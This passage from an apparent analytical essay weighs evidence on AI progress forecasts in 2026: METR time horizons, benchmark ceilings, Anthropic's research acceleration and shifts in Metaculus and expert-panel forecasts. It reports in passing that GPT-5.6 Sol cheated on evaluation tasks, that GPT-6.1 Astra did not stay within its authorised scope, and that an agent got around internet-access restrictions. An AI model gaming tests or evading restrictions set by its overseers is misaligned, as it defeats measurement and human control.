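Anthropic's figure of roughly 40 is outside this range. To get it from the same formula, the exponent would have to be about 0.25, which would make research depend far more on compute than Greenblatt thinks. Wiblin gives some reasons to take that possibility seriously. Anthropic's research team has grown from tens of people to thousands without radically speeding up its progress. Machine-learning work that took a doctoral student a year a decade ago may now take an afternoon, yet the field has kept roughly the same pace. Alternatively, the survey's figure of 4 may not measure labour acceleration. Greenblatt would accept the claim in that case, but then the survey is little evidence of how close AI is to automating research.

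He also rejected Anthropic's argument that, even if AI had caused the jump, the models responsible would be those before Mythos Preview. He argued that if weaker models had already sped up research substantially, a stronger one should do so even more. His objection is sound, but it is much weaker if Anthropic is right that people made the advances.

Greenblatt's own estimate of 1.55 would make progress about 18% faster than with no AI. Even if the old trend included none of that speedup, the slope would rise only from 15 points a year to 17.7. With 2 points of noise in each measured gain, it would take more than ten months for the scores to favour one slope over the other by 2 to 1, and nearly two years for 20 to 1. So Mythos 5's return to the old pace can't show whether AI had begun to modestly speed up Anthropic's research.

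## Judging speed when the main measure has reached its limit, June to December 2026

Mythos 5 didn't settle whether AI had begun to speed up Anthropic's research, and by June 2026 forecasters were also losing their main way of checking. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at "at least 16 hours". Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's test suite were that long, so it couldn't tell how far above 16 hours the true figure was. In April, the journalist Timothy B. Lee had warned in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

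GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR tested in June, was even harder to measure because it cheated on some of the tasks. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The highest figure is 4.6 doublings above the lowest, or about 18 months of progress at one doubling every four months. With cheating counted as failure, GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly behind Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. An employer who needs the work done properly has good reason to count cheating as failure, but a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to do it without cheating.

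### Why a ceiling cannot lower the left tail

Suppose each of the five longest tasks takes a person 20 hours. The table uses the slope of 0.86 from the first section and treats each task as one independent attempt.

| True 50% horizon | Chance of passing one task | Chance of passing all five | Chance of passing exactly four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 hours | 59% | 7% | 24% |
| 300 hours | 91% | 63% | 31% |
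| 3,000 hours | 99% | 94% | 6% |

A model with a 30-hour horizon is almost as likely to pass exactly four of the five as a model with a 300-hour horizon, although more than a year of progress separates them. The 300-hour model is nine times as likely as the 30-hour model to pass all five, but a 3,000-hour model is only 1.5 times as likely to do so as the 300-hour model.

This matters for the left tail because the missing information is all about fast progress. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours. Two months later, doubling every four months would give a horizon of 17 hours, and doubling every month would give 48. With the spread of 0.75 doublings from the GPT-5 example, the probability of a result of "at least 16 hours" is 55% at the slower pace and 98% at the faster one, a likelihood ratio of 1.8 in favour of the faster pace. By September, the slower pace would give 40 hours and the probabilities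 would be 96% and nearly 100%, so the same result would provide almost no evidence about which pace is right.

GPT-5 lowered the probability in the left tail in 2025 because METR's test suite could have measured a 6-hour horizon and the model's horizon was shorter. A suite that can't measure beyond 16 hours can't produce similar evidence against very fast progress once every plausible pace puts the best models above that limit. The lack of a sharp acceleration on METR's chart in the summer of 2026 therefore gave no new reason to doubt that one was happening.

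### METR's new tasks

METR's public tracker was little help in the meantime. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the last logged update as of 6 October was from 8 May, and METR warns that it may skip some releases. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next full set of results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using longer and more open-ended tasks.

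Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays The Information's report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from September, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If a working week means 40 hours, the horizon had doubled 1.7 times in the seven months since Opus 4.6, or about once every four months.

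The new tasks could provide evidence against the most extreme projection from April, which the old tasks couldn't. That projection started at 87 hours and doubled every month, so it would have reached about 2,600 hours by Astra's release. Most human times in the new suite are estimates, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of about 65 for the projection to be correct.

Smaller errors remain likely. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The analysis couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would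 bias the doubling time too.

Multiplying task length by the same factor may also not always add the same difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the fast growth after GPT-4 may therefore reflect how little harder the tasks became in that range. But growth didn't slow much once the frontier horizon passed 30 minutes. From o3's 121 minutes to Opus 4.6's 12 hours, it doubled about every 115 days.

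A shortage of very long tasks affects the 80% horizon less than the 50% horizon, though both come from the same fitted curve. The 80% horizon has risen unevenly. Metavert lists 66 minutes for GPT-5.2 and 70 for Opus 4.6, while the 50% horizon doubled between those two models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the investor and author Ramez Naam, puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 4 hours.

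That last figure weakens Greenblatt's doubts about early dates. To grow from 4 hours in April 2026 to 160 hours by the start of 2028, the horizon must double every 119 days, instead of the 103 days required in August 2025. If the 80% horizon also doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach 160 hours in about November 2027, a schedule Greenblatt had given only a 25% chance. But he had allowed about two more years for AI to automate research engineering, so the trend alone doesn't determine the date of full automation.

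METR's less tidy tasks give some reason to keep that allowance. METR asked models to design AI evaluations for its staff to use, and the staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised, and thought researchers needed to do much more work on tasks like these. However, Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. There are too few of these tasks to estimate a doubling time from that improvement.

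### A steady index and a leap on ARC-AGI-3

GPT-6 Astra scored 167 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 17 points above GPT-5. The releases were 392 days apart, so the frontier rose by about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of 14 to 15. At 14 points a year, Astra would have scored 165, and a 2-point difference is within the noise. At 30 points a year from August 2025, it would have scored about 182. The index is therefore very strong evidence that the public frontier did not advance at double speed for the whole period. But a doubling of speed that began in June 2026 would have added only about 4 points by September, so the index can't rule out a recent doubling.

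Astra's result was far more impressive on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI explores unfamiliar environments and works out how to solve them. People can solve all of them. The best model scored 0.5% in March, Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the foundation calls the model a "meaningful step change".

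Epoch AI's formula for the index shows how both results can be right. To go from Opus 4.6's 0.5% to Astra's 62.7%, the gain in capability multiplied by the benchmark's slope has to equal 5.8. At the index's usual pace, the frontier would have gained about 9 points between the two models, so ARC-AGI-3 would need a slope of about 0.65 per point, roughly three times that of the original ARC-AGI. Part of the leap may therefore come from the test being steep, meaning that scores stay near zero and then rise quickly as models improve, and the rest from Astra being unusually good at this kind of problem.

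The score also depends on the setup. On the same day, the foundation scored Astra at 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. The score rose 37 points with no change of model, which is a good reason not to infer a rate of progress from this benchmark.

The Effective Altruism Forum essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* goes further and argues that benchmarks can rank models but can't measure how far apart they are, because a small gain in score could reflect a large gain in capability, or the reverse. The objection also applies to the ECI, because its even spacing comes from a statistical model. Forecasters can still check whether the index predicts other measures, such as the time horizon, but AI research could be speeding up even if the index rises in a straight line.

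One of Astra's jumps is harder to attribute to a steep benchmark. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers tasks that a model must answer at once, without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that the time horizon on these tasks would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They estimate that Astra's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, which may put it more than three years ahead of that forecast. But Astra scored close to the top of this suite too, and their full range is 8 minutes to an hour.

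### Forecasting from uplift and revenue

The AI Futures Project had already looked for ways to depend less on METR's chart. In August 2026 it added two to its forecasts of the automated coder. The one it preferred uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The forecasters assume that the benefit, which is the uplift *u* minus one, doubles at regular intervals:

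$$\text{time to automated coder} = T \log_2\!\left(\frac{u_{\text{target}}-1}{u_{\text{now}}-1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time *T* of 5 months. This gives 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and a date of about May 2028. The full model's median target is 32, which adds less than four months. By contrast, the target time horizons in Lifland and Jurkovic's 2025 forecast differed by a factor of 80.

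The weak point is the measurement of today's uplift. Kokotajlo thought 1.04 was roughly a lower bound, and starting from there would take 44 months. The doubling time relies heavily on surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose own estimates would put it at about 3.5 months even after correcting for Mythos being ahead of trend. It isn't affected if staff exaggerate the benefit by a constant factor, but it comes out too short if they exaggerate more as the tools become more exciting.

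For the other new method, the forecasters found that the leading AI company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, then guessed what revenue would accompany an automated coder. Revenue is easier to measure than uplift, but it also depends on how much computing power a company devotes to customers. The combined revenue of several companies can also accelerate without any of them growing faster. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that frontier companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI had grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, both at steady rates, so the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

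Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him much the same date. He had set the inputs without calculating the results, but he supplied the guesses for all three, and the forecasters acknowledged that their existing views might have subconsciously biased them. The agreement is therefore some evidence for the date, but weaker evidence than agreement among three separate forecasters would be.

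They also compared events with *AI 2027* and found reality moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures they included. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. Uplift lagged furthest behind, partly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. The average pace is also a poor guide to this scenario because its most dramatic part depends on a late acceleration. Still, the scenario's dates, which had looked like the extreme early end of the forecast in August 2025, were off by only months a year later.

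### How fast was Anthropic's research moving?

By Anthropic's own measure, which relies on ratings by its models, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. This share is easy to mistake for a speedup. If Claude did that 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work would go 1.35 times as fast overall.

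In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry, and called on companies to slow down. But when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 that month, the company found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. METR (2026) had ten business days to test the model on five tasks, including a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

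METR then got much better access when four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, as recounted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In their report of 5 November, they concluded that since October 2025 Anthropic had been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On the Anthropic ECI, the new slope was 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

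Later estimates overturned Anthropic's June conclusion that its progress had returned to the old pace after Mythos Preview. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* traces the rise in the company's own estimates from at least 1.5 with Opus 5.5 to 1.7 with Claude Haiku 5.5. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Results from the public models alone were still consistent with a jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old pace. METR got 1.9 by adding models that Anthropic hadn't released.

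According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three of them finished training between July and October. The last one strongly affects the slope because it is at the end of the line. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and suspected that this model belongs to the large Mythos class. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the points quite well. On that reading, the pace is about 25 points a year instead of 29, so the jump explains only part of the surprise.

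METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Without AI, progress would then be about 1.2 times the old pace. By Greenblatt's formula from the previous section, the speedup from AI implies that staff work roughly four times as fast, whereas his own estimate in April was 1.55. Anthropic's staff gave a much higher average, about 12 with the best internal model. If that figure measured true coding uplift, it would be less than one doubling short of Kokotajlo's target of 20. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these quick Slack polls very weak evidence.

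METR also listed reasons why its estimate might be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, so a return to the normal pace would look like an acceleration. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with the frontier. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the speedup, though they don't determine how much of it AI caused. METR's finding rules out only one of those inputs as an explanation, faster growth in training compute.

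OpenAI's figures are another reason for caution. On its own version of the ECI, frontier models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT. That rate is about a sixth higher than Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's researchers use AI agents heavily, but its specialists still credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

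Outsiders can't settle the matter, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared without most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which Anthropic removed. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), argued that publishing the causes of the speedup could help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it hard to tell exactly how much AI was contributing. A forecaster therefore has to decide how far to trust METR's judgment. METR depends on Anthropic for access, which is a reason for some doubt, but Zvi notes that its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

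The effect on early dates depends mostly on whether the pace keeps rising. The table shows how long various amounts of progress would take, with each amount expressed as the number of years it would have taken at the old pace. The last column is an invented example of a feedback loop, in which the pace starts at double the old one and doubles again every year.

| Progress still needed | At the old pace | At double the old pace | Doubled and still accelerating |
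|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years' worth | 24 months | 12 months | 9 months |
| 4 years' worth | 48 months | 24 months | 15 months |
| 8 years' worth | 96 months | 48 months | 23 months |

METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and wasn't confident in the conclusion. The last column depends on this conclusion, because if experiments, data or human judgment begin to limit research, Anthropic could stay at twice its old speed or drop back.

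### What agents did with real research work

Naam thinks forecasters should pay less attention to benchmarks and more to what AI agents accomplish inside AI companies. He calculates that these agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for badly specified tasks. Estimates that convert ECI scores into METR time horizons are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

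If that gap were constant, it would delay the dates by 20 months without changing the speed, because a factor of 33 is five doublings at four months each. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* from November allow a rough check. Between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's kind of curve through the middle of each range gives these horizons:

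| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The same data show fairly fast progress at a 50% success rate and very slow progress at 80%. The 80% figures are much less reliable because they require extrapolating far below the two-hour tasks. Naam worked from more detailed data and reached a similar conclusion about slow growth, but that conclusion depends heavily on the choice of success rate.

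Which success rate matters depends on how much trouble a failure causes. A rate of 50% may be plenty if a researcher can run four agents and quickly spot the one that succeeded, but even 80% may be too low if every result needs careful checking. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for running models at scale, so whether they succeed often enough will also differ from job to job. The company warns, as iXBT notes, that staff may have changed the tasks they delegate as agents improved. If they now delegate harder work, the success rates understate the progress.

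These results weaken METR's finding less than they weaken the case for full automation within a few months. AI can speed up research a good deal while people still choose the projects and correct the failures. To replace those people, it would have to do the jobs it now fails at three times out of four.

### Withheld models and interrupted training

Public releases had become a worse guide to what companies could do. At the end of September, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had also paused parts of its training during the summer, and paused more in September after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access.

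A company that withholds a model can look the same from outside as one that has slowed its progress by pausing training, even though its internal models are still improving. Suppose those models improve by 20 points a year, and the delay before release grows from two months to six over a year. The public then sees only eight months of gains that year, or about 13 points, and may conclude that progress is slowing. When the company later shortens the delay, the public sees a jump even though internal progress did not speed up.

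The hidden lead is usually modest. On METR's chart, dprkay found two unreleased Anthropic models only 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models with the same dates, which is about three weeks of progress at the new pace. But even a small lead can alter an estimated slope when only a few models have come out since a possible change in pace.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November, and Google released Gemini Neon. Zvi's *AI #196* reports very positive early reactions to Neon. It also reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is impressive evidence of what AI can do when a computer can check the work, but much weaker evidence about the judgment that AI research requires.

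Pauses also raise the question of what a forecast assumes. In August the AI Futures Project clarified that its dates are conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. Its forecasters admitted they had been unclear about this before, and some had been assuming it all along. The unconditional chance of an early date is

$$P(\text{early}) = P(\text{early} \mid \text{no slowdown})\,P(\text{no slowdown}) + P(\text{early} \mid \text{slowdown})\,P(\text{slowdown})$$

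Suppose the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 is 40% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 30%. The overall chance of full automation by then is 31%. If alarming evidence raises the chance without a slowdown to 50%, but raises the chance of a slowdown to 50% as well, the overall chance falls slightly, to 30%. Two forecasters who agree about the technology can therefore publish left tails of different sizes because they disagree about how likely a slowdown is.

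### The revisions of November

METR's report moved many forecasts earlier. According to Mother Jones, Kokotajlo wrote that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". Ajeya Cotra thought some of the evidence, read naively, implied extreme superintelligence within a year. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones describes his view as an outlier even among people who worry about such risks, most of whom still expected them to be a few years away.

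In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi disagrees with the AI Futures Project about whether AI that can fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027. He puts the chance at "not so far under 50%", and would be surprised but not shocked if, without a slowdown, nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks some people now treat 2027 as the baseline when it should be only a possibility.

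He also thought many of them were correcting an old mistake, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing an acceleration for months and a forecaster who believed them had little left to learn from METR. This is a fair criticism of anyone who had ignored the companies altogether. But the companies had an interest in reporting an acceleration, and Anthropic's own estimate in September was below a twofold speedup. A forecaster who had only half believed them could reasonably change their view after hearing from an outside team with access to unreleased models.

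## How expert panels and forecasting platforms moved, and how accurate they were

Kokotajlo, Greenblatt, Cotra and Zvi read one another's work, so when they all revise their forecasts in the same direction, they may be reacting partly to each other. Forecasting platforms and expert panels offer a check because they include more people. If GPT-5 made very fast progress less likely, and Opus 4.6 made it more likely again, the forecasts of these larger groups should have moved the same way, though perhaps by less.

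### The Metaculus crowd

Metaculus combines forecasts from anyone who signs up. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) had been answered by 1,663 people by July 2025. A weakly general system has to pass a fixed list of tests, including a Turing test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. Passing these tests is much easier than automating AI research.

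The platform gives the 25th and 75th percentiles as well as the median, and the 25th is a rough guide to the left tail. The December 2024 values come from a copy with an older title, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*.

| Date of forecast | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Wait until the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2024 | 10 September 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 5 October 2029 | 24 months |
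| 18 July 2025 | 28 December 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 9 May 2030 | 21 months |
| 31 August 2025 | 9 January 2026 | 19 April 2027 | 5 June 2030 | 20 months |
| 30 October 2025 | not known | 17 October 2027 | not known | 24 months |
| 20 June 2026 | 11 November 2026 | 23 June 2028 | March 2032 | 24 months |
| 26 October 2026 | 23 September 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 1 November 2029 | 10 months |

Between 18 July and 31 August 2025, a period that included GPT-5's release, the crowd's lower quartile moved only 12 days later and its median only 13 days earlier. Greenblatt's cut in August mostly reflected the earlier releases of 2025, but the crowd's lower quartile had not moved further away over those months either. It was 263 days away in December 2024 and 163 days away in July 2025.

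Inertia may be one reason the Metaculus median didn't move sooner. The question had 1,674 forecasters by the end of August, only 11 more than in July, and many of the earlier ones may not have revisited their forecasts. Over two months in the autumn, the median date became six months later, which fits the general pessimism of the time better than a reaction to GPT-5.

Comparing forecasts from two dates cannot isolate the effect of one release, because other things happen in between. OpenAI announced its gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad on 19 July, the day after the first of the two summer readings. Good news from the Olympiad and bad news from GPT-5 might have cancelled out, or forecasters might have ignored both.

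A better method is to ask people beforehand how they would react to each possible result, which makes it much easier to trace a later change of mind to its cause. METR (2025) tried something similar in a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, asking 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) to forecast AI's future acceleration and effects on society under several hypothetical conditions. However, 18 people are too few to represent a field.

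### Dates that slip because nothing happens

From December 2024 to June 2026, the crowd's median date moved 18 months later. Because 18 months had also passed, the date was as far away as before, so the change doesn't indicate growing pessimism.

When a date passes without the event, a forecaster should remove the probability that was on it and rescale the rest. If *F* is the cumulative probability in the old forecast and no other news arrives, the new median *m* satisfies

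$$F(m) = \frac{1 + F(\text{today})}{2}$$

The right-hand side is the halfway point of the remaining probability. If the chance of arrival is the same every month, the median stays the same distance ahead, so it moves one day later every day.

The forecast of 31 August 2025 put about 34% on dates before 20 June 2026, if its probability was spread evenly between the quartiles. Ruling out those dates moves the median to the point where the old forecast reached 67%, in the spring of 2029. The crowd's actual median in June 2026 was June 2028, which was 14 months later than in August 2025 but most of a year earlier than the passage of time alone would have made it. On this reading, the news of those months made the crowd expect faster progress.

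The calculation assumes that forecasters remove probability from dates that have passed, but many don't. On 26 October 2026, the lower quartile on Metaculus was 23 September 2026, more than a month earlier, although the question was still open. Some forecasters had probably left old forecasts unchanged. Others may have thought that a system already met the conditions and that Metaculus had not yet recognised it.

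Someone who thinks no such system exists yet must remove that quarter of the probability, which moves the median from September 2027 to the second half of 2028. Part of the apparent jump between June and October 2026 may therefore come from disagreement about whether existing systems count, which has little to do with the speed of future progress.

A second question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, avoids most of this problem because its early dates are further away. Its criteria include passing a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges actively try to expose the machine, and being able to do physical work through a robot. According to 80,000 Hours, the median went from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 about a year later. Only a few per cent of the probability can have expired in that year, which would move the median by several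 months at most. So most of the 28-month delay came from forecasters changing their minds, in the same direction as Greenblatt.

The median moved back less steadily. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* lists a median of April 2033 for 26 February 2026, three weeks after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. A later copy on Longterm Wiki lists September 2032 for 15 March. The forecast date had moved up by seven months in 17 days, during which METR lowered its estimate for Opus 4.6. By 20 June the median was back at February 2033. Swings of several months are evidently common on this question, and a forecaster shouldn't give them much weight.

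The change by October was much larger. In June, the Metaculus forecast had a lower quartile of 20 March 2029 and an upper quartile of June 2041. By 26 October, the lower quartile was 26 March 2028, the median November 2030 and the upper quartile October 2036. The chance of arrival by the end of 2028 rose from a little under 25% to about 32%. The upper quartile moved by the most years, but the time remaining until the lower quartile fell by about half, from 33 months to 17.

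On 26 July the two medians were still August 2028 and October 2032, so most of the movement came in the following three months. Those months included GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 and Amodei's call for a slowdown. METR's report on Anthropic came out on 5 November, too late to have caused the movement.

### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The panel included AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. In the survey, AGI means a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

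The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming the panel does agree, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

Headlines that give 2050 as the experts' date leave out the condition. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 80% gives about a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and the chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because they combine medians from separate answers.

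On average, the panel's view had changed only slightly since the summer of 2025. Both surveys asked for a rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. But 15% of those 264 people raised their rating by more than a point, and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point.

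The survey also asked for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. At the start of the survey the record was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. For the experts this means

$$\frac{255 \text{ days}}{\log_2(3.4/1.5)} \approx 216 \text{ days per doubling}$$

which is close to METR's long-run trend, the one Cotra had relied on in January.

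On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. For the experts' median to be right, the record could grow by only another tenth in nearly eight months. At one doubling every four months it would reach about 12 hours. (From METR's figure, reaching 160 hours by the start of 2028 takes a doubling every 111 days, instead of the 119 that follow from Naam's 4 hours.)

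The longer-range forecasts implied even slower progress. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of 8 hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. If the horizon doubled every 216 days, it would grow from the experts' median of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours by September 2027. The two expert medians may come from different people, but the gap is hard to explain unless many experts expected progress to slow sharply.

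Forecasts in an earlier wave were also too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers forecasts from November and December 2025 of the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

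According to a note below that article, the test had only 15 problems. The top four models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two more than those four combined. A score of 5 out of 15 is also compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 62%, so it is weak evidence of how far off the experts were. Their other benchmark forecasts, which erred in the same direction, are stronger evidence. The institute had previously found that experts and superforecasters underestimated AI performance on three older tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

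Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with what various groups had predicted. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were nearly the only group that had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Things they expected within six months took between six and 18 months. Todd's own projections from March 2025 were also too slow, although critics had accused him at the time of believing company hype. The ranking doesn't hold for every question, since the superforecasters on the panel expected faster growth in the time horizon than the experts did.

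### Scoring a forecast of something unlikely

If a forecaster gives full automation of AI research a 15% chance by some date and it doesn't happen, the forecast wasn't wrong. Forecasters test this through calibration, which means that events they call 15% likely should happen about 15% of the time. A single forecast can't be calibrated or uncalibrated, but it can still receive a score. With *p* as the stated probability, and *o* equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the two usual scores are

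$$\text{Brier} = (p - o)^2, \qquad \text{Log} = -\ln(\text{probability given to the actual outcome})$$

Lower is better in both cases, and with both rules people get the best expected score by giving their honest probability.

| Forecast | Brier if it doesn't happen | Brier if it happens | Log if it doesn't happen | Log if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.003 | 0.903 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 15% | 0.023 | 0.723 | 0.16 | 1.90 |
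| 25% | 0.063 | 0.563 | 0.29 | 1.39 |

If the event doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 5% scores slightly better than one who said 15%, but the likelihood ratio is only 0.95/0.85, or 1.12, which is weak evidence that the first is the better forecaster. If it does happen, the ratio is 3 to 1 in favor of the one who said 15%. It would typically take 30 to 45 independent forecasts of this kind to reach a ratio of 10 to 1 between them. Nobody has made that many independent forecasts about the automation of AI research, and forecasts for 2027, 2028 and 2029 mostly succeed or fail together.

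The logarithmic score is better than the Brier score for evaluating tail forecasts. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 0.1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.998, hardly worse than the 0.980 for a forecaster who gave it 1%. Their logarithmic scores are 6.9 and 4.6, which better reflects how much more confident the first forecaster was that the event wouldn't happen.

AI reached gold-level performance at the Olympiad in July 2025, which forecasters had thought unlikely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 80 experts and 89 superforecasters on 172 questions (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The superforecasters gave this result a 2.3% chance and the experts gave it 8.6%. The superforecasters' logarithmic score is therefore 3.8 and the experts' is 2.5, where lower is better, and the likelihood ratio is 3.7 in the experts' favour. About 20 similar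 forecasts in which the event didn't happen would cancel out the experts' advantage.

But this is one of the most striking results from a long list of questions. If forty of those questions had been about events with a true chance of 2.3%, we would expect roughly one of the events to happen. A fair score also counts all the unlikely events that didn't happen.

Some Metaculus forecasts have instead been too early. The Decoder once reported a median of January 2026 for weakly general AI, and that month passed with the question still open. Lower quartiles of September 2025, December 2025 and January 2026 also passed. These misses are only weak evidence of poor calibration, because half of all events should come after the median and three quarters after the lower quartile. The dates also all belong to the same question, so they amount to one trial.

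The crowd may therefore have predicted weakly general AI too early, while experts in the same period predicted benchmark progress too late. Both errors can occur together because a milestone with several conditions isn't reached until every condition is met, including any test that companies no longer run.

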